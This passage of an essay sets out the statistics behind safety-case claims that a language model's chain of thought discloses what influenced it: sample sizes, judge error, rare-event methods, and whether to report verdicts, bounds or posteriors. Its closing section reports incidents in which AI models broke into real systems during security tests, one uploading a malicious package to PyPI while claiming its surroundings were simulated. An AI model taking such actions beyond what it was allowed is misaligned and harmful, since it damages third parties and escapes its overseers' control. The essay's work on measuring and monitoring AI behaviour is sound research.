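If accuracy is 90% in both groups and the margin is 2 percentage points, this comes to about 2,800 cases per group. An equivalence test needs about 3,900 because it can fail on either side. The 20% chance of failing a model with no real difference is split between the two sides, so 1.282 replaces 0.842.

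These numbers assume that there is no true difference. If the new condition is really 1 point worse, it is still inside the 2-point margin, but a non-inferiority test needs about 11,600 cases per group to show that. Halving the distance between the true difference and the margin multiplies the number of cases needed by about four.

Even if paraphrasing changed nothing, the earlier paraphrase example would have needed about 1,700 problems per group instead of 500 for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within its 3-point margin.

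Using the same problems in both conditions sharply reduces the number of problems needed. If *s* is the share of problems whose result changes between conditions, *s* replaces the sum of the two variance terms. In the earlier paired example, 6% of results changed. At that rate, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs about 1,300 problems in total.

In *CoVeR*, Roh and Han (2026) studied an AI search agent that uses a second model after each search to check whether it has found enough to answer the question. They wanted to skip most of these checks without losing accuracy. On 1,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, the agent with the shortcut got 30.4% right, compared with 30.6% for an agent that always used its full search budget. Their non-inferiority test, at the stricter 2.5% level, ruled out a loss of 1.5 points but not a loss of 1 point. An unpaired test with the 1.5-point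 margin and 80% power would have needed nearly 15,000 questions for each agent.

On another of Roh and Han's datasets, the second model almost never told the agent to stop, so skipping its checks could hardly change anything. They rightly exclude that result from their headline figure. A cue that rarely changes an answer causes the same problem, and developers can't detect it with a sample-size formula.

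### What raises the count

All these numbers assume independent cases, and prompts that a tester writes from the same question, for example by rewording it, are not independent. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *k* is the number of cases per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between cases from the same question, which is 0 if the cases are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. With three cases per question and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1.5, so the developer needs 50% more cases.

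Suppose a developer reports 300 clean cases from 60 questions, five from each. If the cases are independent, the upper bound is 1%. In the worst case, the correlation between cases from the same question is 1, so the extra prompts add nothing and the bound is 4.9%, the same as for 60 cases. The developer can't estimate the correlation from these data because they contain no failures. The developer could borrow an estimate from an older model that failed more often, but using one case per question is safer.

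The normal approximation also gives upper bounds that are too low when failures are few. After a single case with no failure, it gives an upper bound of 0%. For 1 failure in 100 cases, it gives 2.6%, while the exact binomial bound is 4.7%. The planning formula uses the same approximation, so a developer should use it to estimate the number of cases and then check the plan with the binomial distribution.

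The number of separate claims can matter more than either of these. A developer might want to show that unfaithfulness is below 1% for each of five types of task, such as coding, research and customer service. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model that is acceptable on every type has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of passing all five tests. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 96% power per test. At a true rate of 0.5%, that takes about 3,200 cases per type, or 16,000 in total, compared with 2,000 for a single claim about the average.

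The single claim is weaker because a model that averages 1% across five equally common types of task could have a rate of 5% in coding and zero in the others. A developer who can't set five separate limits should at least set one for the most dangerous type of task.

The risk of a false claim rises when a developer runs five tests and advertises whichever ones the model passes, but not when the model must pass all five. Even if the model is exactly at the limit on all five types, it will pass at least one test about 23% of the time. Testing each type at the 1% level brings this below 5% and raises the clean-record requirement from 299 to 459 cases per type.

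Combining separate bounds also makes the overall bound too pessimistic. Suppose each of the five types has 60 clean cases. If the mix of tasks in the test matches the mix in use, the 300 cases together support an upper bound of 1% on the overall rate. The bound for each type alone is 4.9%, so assuming the worst for all five at once gives an overall bound of 4.9%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because the pessimism compounds well beyond the intended 5% when people combine several such bounds.

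### A complete plan

Suppose a developer wants to work out how many model runs it needs to support one bounded claim. It sets a limit of 5% on the rate of unfaithful reasoning, based on the harm it would tolerate, and expects a true rate of 1%. In tests on labelled cases, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 5%, and at least an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate is 1%.

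The judge's mistakes change both rates, so the test compares flagged rates instead of true ones:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate for a model at the limit | 0.85 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% | 5.2% |
| Flagged rate for the expected model | 0.85 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% | 1.84% |
| Independent influenced cases | planning formula with these two rates | 203 |
| Allowing for related cases | 203 × 1.5 | 305 |
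| Prompts to try, if the cue works on 16% | 305/0.16 | about 1,900 |
| Model runs, at 60 per prompt | 1,900 × 60 | about 114,000 |

The 16% is the lower of the two survival rates that outside users of OpenAI's tests found on science questions. The 60 is the number of runs per question in OpenAI's filter.

With 203 independent cases, the model passes if the judge flags 5 or fewer. By the exact binomial calculation, a model at the limit passes 4.5% of the time and the expected model 83% of the time. Allowing a sixth flag would raise the pass rate for a model at the limit to 9.3%. The 5-flag rule works with as few as 200 cases; at 199, a model at the limit passes just over 5% of the time. The formula was therefore slightly cautious. For the 305 related cases, the pass mark rises roughly in proportion, to 7 flags.

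The plan treats the judge's accuracy as known. If the sensitivity is really 0.75, a model at the limit passes about 8% of the time instead of 4.5%, so a cautious developer would plan with the lower end of the interval around the sensitivity estimate.

The expected model would receive about 3.7 flags in 203 cases, and 2 of them would be false. It is therefore worth having people reread the few flagged cases. If they remove every false flag and keep every genuine one, the developer needs about 146 independent cases instead of 203, with a pass mark of 2. This reduces the total from 114,000 model runs to about 82,000.

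Nearly all the effort goes into finding influenced cases, since the judge reads only 305 chains of thought. A stronger cue would make these cases easier to find, but like METR's special prompt, it would probably also make the model look more faithful than it is.

Lowering the limit fivefold, to 1%, increases the number of runs more than tenfold. With the same judge and an expected rate of 0.2%, the plan needs about 2,150 independent cases and 1.2 million runs. The increase is this large because most flags are now false and the two flagged rates are close together.

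### Why very low rates are out of reach

Some safety arguments need rates far below 1%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean influenced cases. If 16% of prompts survive and each prompt needs 60 runs, that means more than a billion model runs.

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failing during a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the system fails about once every 10 billion hours. If engineers tested one copy, they would wait more than a million years on average to see the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

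Repairing the program after each failure does not solve this problem. In one experiment, removing a handful of bugs cut a program's failure probability from 98% per input to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Developers can test language models faster than flight controls, because they can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for real flights. Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing helps. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 1.3 years on average to see its first failure. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. For chains of thought, the judge makes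 that decision, and a judge that wrongly flags 1 faithful case in 100 would raise thousands of false alarms for every real instance of a one-in-a-million problem.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. They start from a kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate. If a program has then run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is:

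*t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running without failure for the next 1,000 and a 9% chance for the next 10,000. By the same reasoning, a model with 299 clean cases has about a 50% chance that the next 299 will also be clean. If it meets 3,000 cases of this kind a year, it has a 9% chance of a clean year.

A developer can claim more than this only with a strong prior belief from another source. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million only by more or less believing it from the start. They find little to support such a belief. One possible source is a good record with earlier products, but if the observer starts from ignorance and all *n* earlier products succeeded, the expected probability that the next one will succeed is only (*n* + 1)/(*n* +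 2). Five faithful predecessors would give 6/7, or 86%, even if the new model were comparable to them.

Another candidate is redundancy, in which several independently written programs check each other. Two monitors that each miss 1 case in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with such programs the benefit was much smaller than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Measuring how often both monitors fail on the same case requires as much testing as measuring a very low failure rate directly.

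They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it again for a long time. The same applies to retraining. If a developer finds three unfaithful cases, trains the model to disclose those influences and then adds the old clean cases to the new ones, it is counting evidence about the model as it was before retraining.

A very low target can be reasonable even when no feasible test could show that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of one failure in a billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

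### What rare-event methods add

A tester using plain sampling learns very little from a harmless answer. If two prompts both produce harmless answers, the tester counts them equally, even if one prompt had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a 1 in a billion chance. Researchers have recently tried to use these hidden probabilities.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with what they call a query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. The most dangerous queries matter most, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a more dangerous worst one. The method tries to predict how much more dangerous:

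1. It estimates *p* for each query in a small test set, using the model's own output probabilities or repeated sampling.
2. It converts each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. It extends the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

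Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line at the top end for many kinds of distribution. Evaluators can then extend the line from a test of 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were useful but rough. They came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time when predicting the worst query's probability of producing particular harmful instructions, and 86% of the time in misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which they say might not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

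The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which matters more for a bounded claim. That rate is reasonable for a forecast, which should err in both directions, but a 95% upper confidence bound may fall below the true risk at most 5% of the time. The method does not guarantee this, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for later work.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, do offer a guarantee. They predict how many responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, then use held-out prompts to adjust the prediction into a lower bound that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as about 90%. The guarantee holds even if successive responses depend on each other, but the new prompts must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It is also an average over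 prompts, so the 10% for which the bound is wrong could include the most dangerous ones, and a safety case would still have to deal with those.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost of measuring each prompt's probability. They use importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe copy, sample responses from the copy, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it:

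estimated rate = average of [*P*(response | original)/*P*(response | unsafe copy) × harmful]

"Harmful" is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not. If the copy writes a certain harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original, each time it appears in the copy's output counts as one thousandth of a failure.

On five open-weight models, the estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas plain sampling with that many would most likely find nothing. Sampling only one response per prompt can also miss harmful behavior. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

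Rewording a request without trying to trick the model often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. One request had an estimated probability of zero for Qwen2.5 7B, but one of its 25 rewordings had a probability of 14%. So a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another. Angell and colleagues also predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and their predictions fit well. But they split 7,725 reworded queries at random into a test set and a "deployment" set, so different wordings of the same request very probably ended up in both, which would make this an easier test than one on entirely new requests.

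To estimate a very low unfaithfulness rate this way, a developer would need a copy of the model that hides planted cues more often but in the same ways as the original. If the original's rare omissions are of a kind that the copy almost never produces, a few hundred samples will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low without looking uncertain. This is a serious worry because artificially unfaithful reasoning was a poor guide to the natural kind in the classifier experiments by Angdembay and colleagues.

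Long chains of thought also make the weights unstable. Each weight is a product with one factor per token (a word or part of a word). If the copy and the original differ by just 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit this by having the unsafe copy write only the beginning of a response and the original model write the rest. They outline an extension to reasoning models but tested only models that answer directly. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which developers have but most outside evaluators don't, and every mistake the judge makes carries over into the estimate.

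Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that estimates like these come without a guarantee, and they offer a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. Their algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, provided that the judge is right about what counts as harmful.

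In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, plain sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful responses, which put their probability between 0 and 5.2%. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. This lower bound refutes a claim that the model never gives a harmful response, or gives one less than once in 10 million attempts. It cannot support a claim that harmful responses are rare, because it is compatible with any higher rate. The upper bound still comes from ordinary binomial sampling.

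In principle, the tree search could give an upper bound on unfaithfulness by adding up the probability of the branches that mention the cue. A branch can be counted as soon as it mentions the cue, because nothing the model writes later can undo the mention. If these branches accounted for 99% of the probability, the model would fail to mention the cue at most 1% of the time on that prompt. But the search would have to cover almost all of the model's likely wordings, and even a moderately long chain of thought has far too many. The method also works on only one prompt at a time, while a safety case makes a claim about many.

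## Tests, intervals or probabilities: the debate over how to report the result

Two developers test their models for undisclosed influences. The first sets a limit of 3% on the unfaithfulness rate, runs 100 influenced cases and finds no failures. The 95% upper confidence bound is 2.95%, so the model passes. The second sets a limit of 0.5%, runs 2,000 cases and finds 8 failures. Its model fails because a test of that size allows at most 4 failures under the 0.5% limit.

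But the second model's upper bound is about 0.72%, a quarter of the first model's. Someone who reads only "passed" and "failed" would prefer the first model, although the evidence supports a much stronger claim about the second. (The first model may still be the more faithful of the two, but 100 cases are too few to show it.)

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether researchers should publish verdicts like these or only the estimates behind them.

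### The case for estimates

Cumming (2014), in *The New Statistics*, urges psychologists to ask how large an effect is instead of whether there is one, and to leave out significance tests wherever possible. Cumming compares this with an opinion poll, where most readers understand "53%, with an error margin of 2%" and learn more from it than they would from "significantly greater than 50%".

Cumming also simulated 25 repetitions of one experiment, with two groups of 32 people and a true difference of half a standard deviation. Only the random samples changed, yet the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to about 0.75. A 95% interval has about an 83% chance of containing the next repetition's estimate, so it gives readers some idea of what another experiment would find, while a single p-value gives them almost none.

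This comparison is a little unfair to p-values, because bounds also vary from sample to sample. If a model's true rate is 2%, a test of 100 cases will usually find between 0 and 4 failures, which puts the upper bound between 2.95% and 8.9%. The advantage of the bound is that a small test produces a high one.

In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017), McShane, Gal and colleagues object to basing decisions on any purely statistical threshold. A cut-off such as 0.05 fixes a trade-off between the two kinds of error, but the right trade-off depends on the costs, benefits and probabilities of the outcomes. For regulatory and business decisions, they recommend calculating these directly. In their example, a firm sends a costly offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit, so its threshold is an amount of money rather than a statistical cut-off.

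The second developer could compare the expected cost of releasing the model with the benefit. Suppose that 50 harmful acts a year would be visible only in the chain of thought, that each undetected act costs $1 million, and that releasing the model is worth $2 million a year. The estimated rate of 0.4% implies 0.2 undetected acts a year, at a cost of $200,000, so release is worthwhile even though the model failed its test.

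If each act costs $20 million instead, the expected cost is $4 million and the developer should not release. So the argument about the limit becomes an argument about costs, and outsiders would still need to check the developer's figures.

### The case for tests

In 2019, *The American Statistician* published 43 articles on how to move beyond the 0.05 threshold. Lakens (2024) read them all for *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05* and found that the most common recommendation was to keep testing, but against a range of effects that matter instead of against zero.

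Even supporters of estimation compare intervals with a threshold when they need a decision. Lakens quotes Calin-Jageman and Cumming, who imagine a drug that improves outcomes by 10%, with an interval from 2% to 18%. They say the drug is suitable if the required standard is an improvement of at least 1%, because the whole interval lies above 1%, and Lakens points out that this comparison is a test.

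Lakens also counted McShane and colleagues among those whose proposals still depend on a critical value. Gelman, one of those colleagues, objected that a decision based on expected costs and benefits uses no p-value and no cut-off that depends on the data alone. *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (Gelman, 2024) repeats the recommendation to weigh costs and benefits while accounting for uncertainty. I think Gelman is right that this is a different method. But Lakens's practical complaint that researchers can rarely put numbers on the costs and benefits is harder to answer.

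Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, defend tests on more philosophical grounds. They argue that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that probably would have found its flaws if it had any. They call the probability of finding such flaws the severity of the test. Testing a claim therefore requires being able to name results that would not count in its favour, and that requires a threshold.

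Their example of what can go wrong is a press release in which the drug company InterMune announced that a drug improved survival in a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its main goal, and the benefit appeared only in a subgroup that the chief executive had found by searching the unblinded data. A US court convicted the executive of wire fraud. On appeal, the defence cited a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association that warned against relying on p-value thresholds alone.

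A developer whose model fails a faithfulness test could do something similar by publishing a bound only for stolen answer keys, the cue models disclose most often. Reporting an interval instead of a p-value would not help, because choosing the subset after seeing the results distorts both. Cumming agrees that this is a danger and wants researchers to commit to their full plan in advance. They can do that without a pass mark, but a pass mark makes it much harder to present a disappointing result as a success.

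The best-known call to "retire" statistical significance, a 2019 comment in *Nature* by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, still accepts p-values as a decision criterion in specialized applications, such as checking whether a manufacturing process meets a quality standard. Mayo and Hand complain that limiting p-values to such uses would deprive scientists of a general tool. But deciding whether a model is fit for release is much more like quality control than like testing a scientific theory, so even prominent opponents of thresholds have left room for one in a safety case.

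### The numbers both sides share

Both sides agree on the arithmetic. If a developer publishes an interval, readers can use it to work out the result of the equivalence test for any margin.

Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Discuss practical importance of results based on interval estimates and p-value functions*, describe a 95% interval as the set of all values with a p-value above 0.05. They prefer to call it a compatibility interval because it shows which values are compatible with the data if the assumptions are correct, and those assumptions may not warrant confidence. They say it is even better to plot the p-value for every possible value as a curve.

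Mayo and Hand arrive at almost the same curve from the opposite side. Instead of setting a single cut-off after the data are in, they recommend reporting the severity of many claims of the form "the true value is below *r*". If a test finds *x* failures in *n* cases, then:

severity of "the rate is below *r*" = P(more than *x* failures in *n* cases, if the rate is *r*)

This is one minus the p-value for the null hypothesis that the rate is at least *r*. It is also the confidence level at which *r* would be the upper bound. For the two developers, it gives:

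| Limit | No failures in 100 cases | 8 failures in 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 67% |
| 0.75% | 53% | 96% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

For a limit of 1%, the first developer has 63% confidence and the second has 99.8%. The first has higher confidence only for limits below about 0.36%, because eight failures are evidence against a rate that low, while 100 clean cases provide very little evidence either way.

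Ferrara's study of introspection already contains three points on such a curve, because it gives the tightest margin at three significance levels.

### The probability that the rate is below the limit

None of the percentages in that table is the probability that the model meets the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which describes how likely each rate is after the test.

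Physiotherapy journal editors once argued that researchers need to know the probability that a null hypothesis is true. Lakens replied that only God knows this probability, in a response reprinted in *d lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors* (2022). Researchers can still calculate it from a stated prior, but the result depends on that prior.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* cases with no failures:

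P(rate below *L*) = 1 − (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁺¹

With a uniform prior, 299 clean cases give a 95.1% probability that the rate of unfaithful reasoning is below 1%. The confidence level for the same claim is slightly lower, at 95.0%, because the uniform prior acts like one extra clean case. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, notes that widely spread priors generally give results that agree with significance tests. The large disagreements come from priors that put a lot of probability on one exact value, such as a difference of zero.

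A uniform prior is quite pessimistic here, although it sounds neutral. Before the test, it gives only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%, and it implies that the average model conceals half of its influences. A developer could reasonably object to these assumptions.

Suppose that the previous model concealed 2 of 20 influences, and that an even more sceptical reader expects the new one to be no different. This reader starts with the uniform prior and counts the 20 old cases as if they were the new model's. After 299 new cases without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 1% is only 62%, and reaching 95% would take 607 such cases. This is too harsh if the developer has retrained the model thoroughly, but the 299 cases don't show how much weight the old ones deserve.

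Bayesian methods also treat early stopping differently, because the posterior depends on the cases observed and not on why the tester stopped. If a developer keeps testing until the posterior probability reaches 95%, even a model exactly at the limit will pass with enough testing. Mayo and Hand cite a study of Bayesian clinical trials in which repeated looks at the data raised the Type I error rate. A Bayesian can reply that 95% of such claims will still be true under any stopping rule if the models come from the stated prior. I find this unconvincing for a safety case because the prior is the part that outsiders are least able to check.

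### Regions of practical equivalence and Bayes factors

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a rule for turning a posterior into a decision. The analyst first chooses a region of practical equivalence, the range of values too small to matter, and then finds the 95% highest-density interval, which contains the most probable values and 95% of the posterior probability. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the analyst accepts that the effect is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, the analyst rejects that claim. Otherwise, the analyst makes no decision.

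If 299 cases show no unfaithful reasoning and the prior is uniform, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.994%, just inside a region from 0 to 1%. For a difference between two conditions, Kruschke's rule is usually stricter than the two one-sided tests, because it requires a 95% interval to fit inside the region rather than a 90% one.

The region plays the same role as a margin, and someone still has to choose it. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* acknowledges that the choice can seem arbitrary and proposes basing it on error rates, power and robustness to the prior. That approach would be wrong for a safety case, where the limit should come from how much harm is tolerated.

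A Bayes factor extends the likelihood ratio to hypotheses that cover a range of rates. It equals the odds after the test divided by the odds before it. With a uniform prior, the odds that the rate is below 1% start at 1 to 99. After 299 clean cases they rise to about 19 to 1, so the Bayes factor is about 1,900.

That number is so large mainly because the alternative includes rates such as 50% or 90%, which would almost never produce a clean record. If "unacceptable" means a rate between 1% and 5%, with all rates in that range equally likely, the Bayes factor falls to about 78. The sceptic's Bayes factor is about 1,400, but the sceptic gives the claim only a 62% chance of being true. A developer who reports a Bayes factor therefore has to say which alternative it used, and readers also need the prior odds to work out how probable the claim is.

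Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared these methods in a 2021 simulation study. The two one-sided tests and Kruschke's rule generally needed more than 250 people in each group to be useful, even with fairly wide margins. The Bayes factor detected equivalence more often in small samples, so the researchers recommended it, especially for studies that cannot be large.

Campbell and Gustafson repeated the whole simulation after adjusting the three methods to have the same maximum Type I error rate, and the methods performed almost identically. Campbell and Gustafson concluded that each method can be reverse-engineered from the others, at least approximately, and that it makes little sense to choose between them on performance.

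Their reply is persuasive, and a faithfulness test shows why it matters. Under a uniform prior, 20 cases without a failure give a Bayes factor of 23 in favour of a failure rate below 1%, and many researchers call anything above 10 strong evidence. But the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% is only 19%, and a model with a rate of exactly 1% would pass all 20 cases 82% of the time. A method that accepts this result gets its extra power by also passing bad models more often.

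*Making 'null effects' informative* treats equivalence tests and the Bayesian methods as complementary. This seems sensible as long as the developer chooses the main analysis before seeing the data.

### Assuming the worst prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty with priors. They may have good reasons to expect a program to be reliable but no way to justify a complete probability distribution. In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues described a solution now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

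Suppose that an assessor has studied how a developer trained a model and gives it a 50% chance of having an unfaithfulness rate of at most 0.1%. Many priors fit that statement. The method looks for the one that gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the rate is at most 1%:

1. It puts the favourable 50% at exactly 0.1%, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so help the model.
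2. It puts the other 50% just above 1%, because that is the unacceptable rate at which a clean record is most likely.

If *θ* is the probability the assessor gives to a rate of at most *a*, the probability of a rate no higher than *L* after *n* clean cases is at least:

*θ*(1 − *a*)ⁿ/[*θ*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

For *a* = 0.1% and *L* = 1%, the results are:

| Prior probability of a rate of at most 0.1% | Lowest probability of a rate of at most 1%, after 299 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95% |
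|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 569 |
| 50% | 94% | 326 |
| 90% | 99% | 83 |

If the assessor can say only that there is a 50% chance that the rate is at most 1%, the method's worst-case prior puts half the probability at exactly 1% and half just above it. No test can distinguish those two rates, so the probability stays at 50% however many clean cases the developer runs. Testing can raise it only if the assessor also has some reason to believe that the rate is well below 1%.

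That belief must come from a source other than the test, and the method is conservative only about what the assessor does not specify. A developer who claims without good grounds that there is a 90% chance the model is excellent will need only 83 cases. The advantage over an ordinary prior is that critics have one number to challenge instead of a whole distribution.

### What 95% confidence says about one model

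The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that a particular model's rate is below its bound, or the share of passing models that are acceptable.

Suppose developers test 1,000 models on 299 cases each, with a limit of 1%, and pass those with no failures. Unknown to them, 900 models have a failure rate of 1.2% and 100 have a failure rate of 0.1%. About 24 of the unacceptable models pass, along with 74 of the acceptable ones. The bound is correct for 976 of the 1,000 models, which is above the guaranteed 95%, but about a quarter of the models that passed are unacceptable.

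Machete traces this kind of calculation to Browner and Newman's comparison of significance tests with medical diagnosis, and objects that the share of true hypotheses is practically impossible to find out. Mayo and Hand add that even a known share would not give the probability for one particular case. It is also unclear whether to calculate the share among all language models, all of one company's models, or all models trained in a certain way. These are good reasons not to attach such a probability to a single model, but a regulator who approves many models should still care how many of those are bad.

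"Confidence" has yet another meaning in safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use it for the degree of belief that a claim is true, given the whole argument for it. They compare it with confidence in a forecast of sun from a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20. In a small part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to have 95% confidence in the conclusion, assuming the components were independent and the argument needed all of them.

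If one of seven such components had only 95% confidence and the other six had 99.3%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 91%. Even if 91% were acceptable, it would be a mistake to use the 95% from a faithfulness test in this calculation, because that figure is not a degree of belief. It doesn't account for whether the judge was accurate, whether the cases were independent, or what anyone knew about the model beforehand. To get a degree of belief, the developer has to state at least part of a prior and then allow for doubts about the judge and the cases.

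### What to publish for a release decision

A company has to decide whether to release a model or not, but people who read its safety case may have different limits. A hospital that wants to use the model might accept an unfaithfulness rate of 0.5%, while a software company might accept 1%. The second developer's result would tell them different things depending on how the developer reported it:

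| What the developer publishes | Reader with a limit of 1% | Reader with a limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: failed at 0.5% | Cannot tell whether the model meets the limit | Knows that the model failed, but not by how much |
| Bound: at most 0.72%, with 95% confidence | Can accept the model | Can see that the bound is too high |
| Curve: 67% at 0.5%, 95% at 0.72%, 99.8% at 1% | Can accept the model, even at 99% confidence | Can see that confidence is only 67% |

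The curve is the most useful of the three to readers, but it also gives the developer the most freedom in choosing what to claim. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a stronger claim with lower confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence, and the curve offers every such combination. The second developer could announce "67% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%", which sounds fairly reassuring even though a model with a rate of exactly 0.5% would do at least this well one time in three.

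So the developer should fix the confidence level and the limit in advance and use both for the release decision. It should publish the curve, preferably as a chart, since Barrett and colleagues recommend visual communication for executives with little technical background. It should also publish the number of failures and cases, the judge's results on labelled cases, and which cases came from the same question. Readers who want a probability can then combine these results with their own prior.

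## How far a bound reaches beyond the test

Every bound so far assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the claim is about, or at least a fair substitute for them. A developer who finds no undisclosed influences in 299 coding cases can say with 95% confidence that the unfaithfulness rate is below 1% on coding cases like those. If customers also ask the model medical questions, the test provides no bound on the rate for those questions.

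### The untested share

Let *c* be the share of influenced cases in real use that the test represents, and let *b* be the upper bound for that share. The developer has no evidence about the rest, so the overall bound has to allow for a model that conceals every influence there:

overall bound = *c* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × 1

If a test puts a 1% bound on unfaithful reasoning in 98% of use, the bound for all use is about 3%, because every case in the untested 2% could be unfaithful. Running a hundred times as many cases of the same kind would lower the overall bound only to about 2%. It would help more to add 20 cases from the untested 2% to the original 299. If none of the 20 showed unfaithful reasoning, the overall bound would fall to about 1.5%, even after splitting the 5% risk of error between the two bounds.

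The shares have to be shares of influenced cases, not of tasks. If influences are ten times as common in the untested 2% of tasks as in the rest, those tasks contain about 17% of the influenced cases, and the overall bound rises to about 18%.

A test can also include every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. If no kind is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the rate of unfaithful reasoning in use is at most three times the rate in the test, so a 1% bound becomes 3%.

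Gaps in coverage are easy to miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which the models also had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident in that set. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as severe.

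### Planted cues and real motives

The motives that matter most in a safety case may come from the model's training or its own earlier actions, and those are harder for a tester to create than a motive written into a prompt.

One of the four incidents shows the difference. Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated. In July Anthropic explained the incidents by saying the models seemed to believe this. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

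Anthropic changed its mind after several experiments. It showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the point where the model committed to the upload, then reran the model from there. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

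So the belief the model wrote down probably did not decide its actions. It still mattered, because a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every run. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum played a part. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

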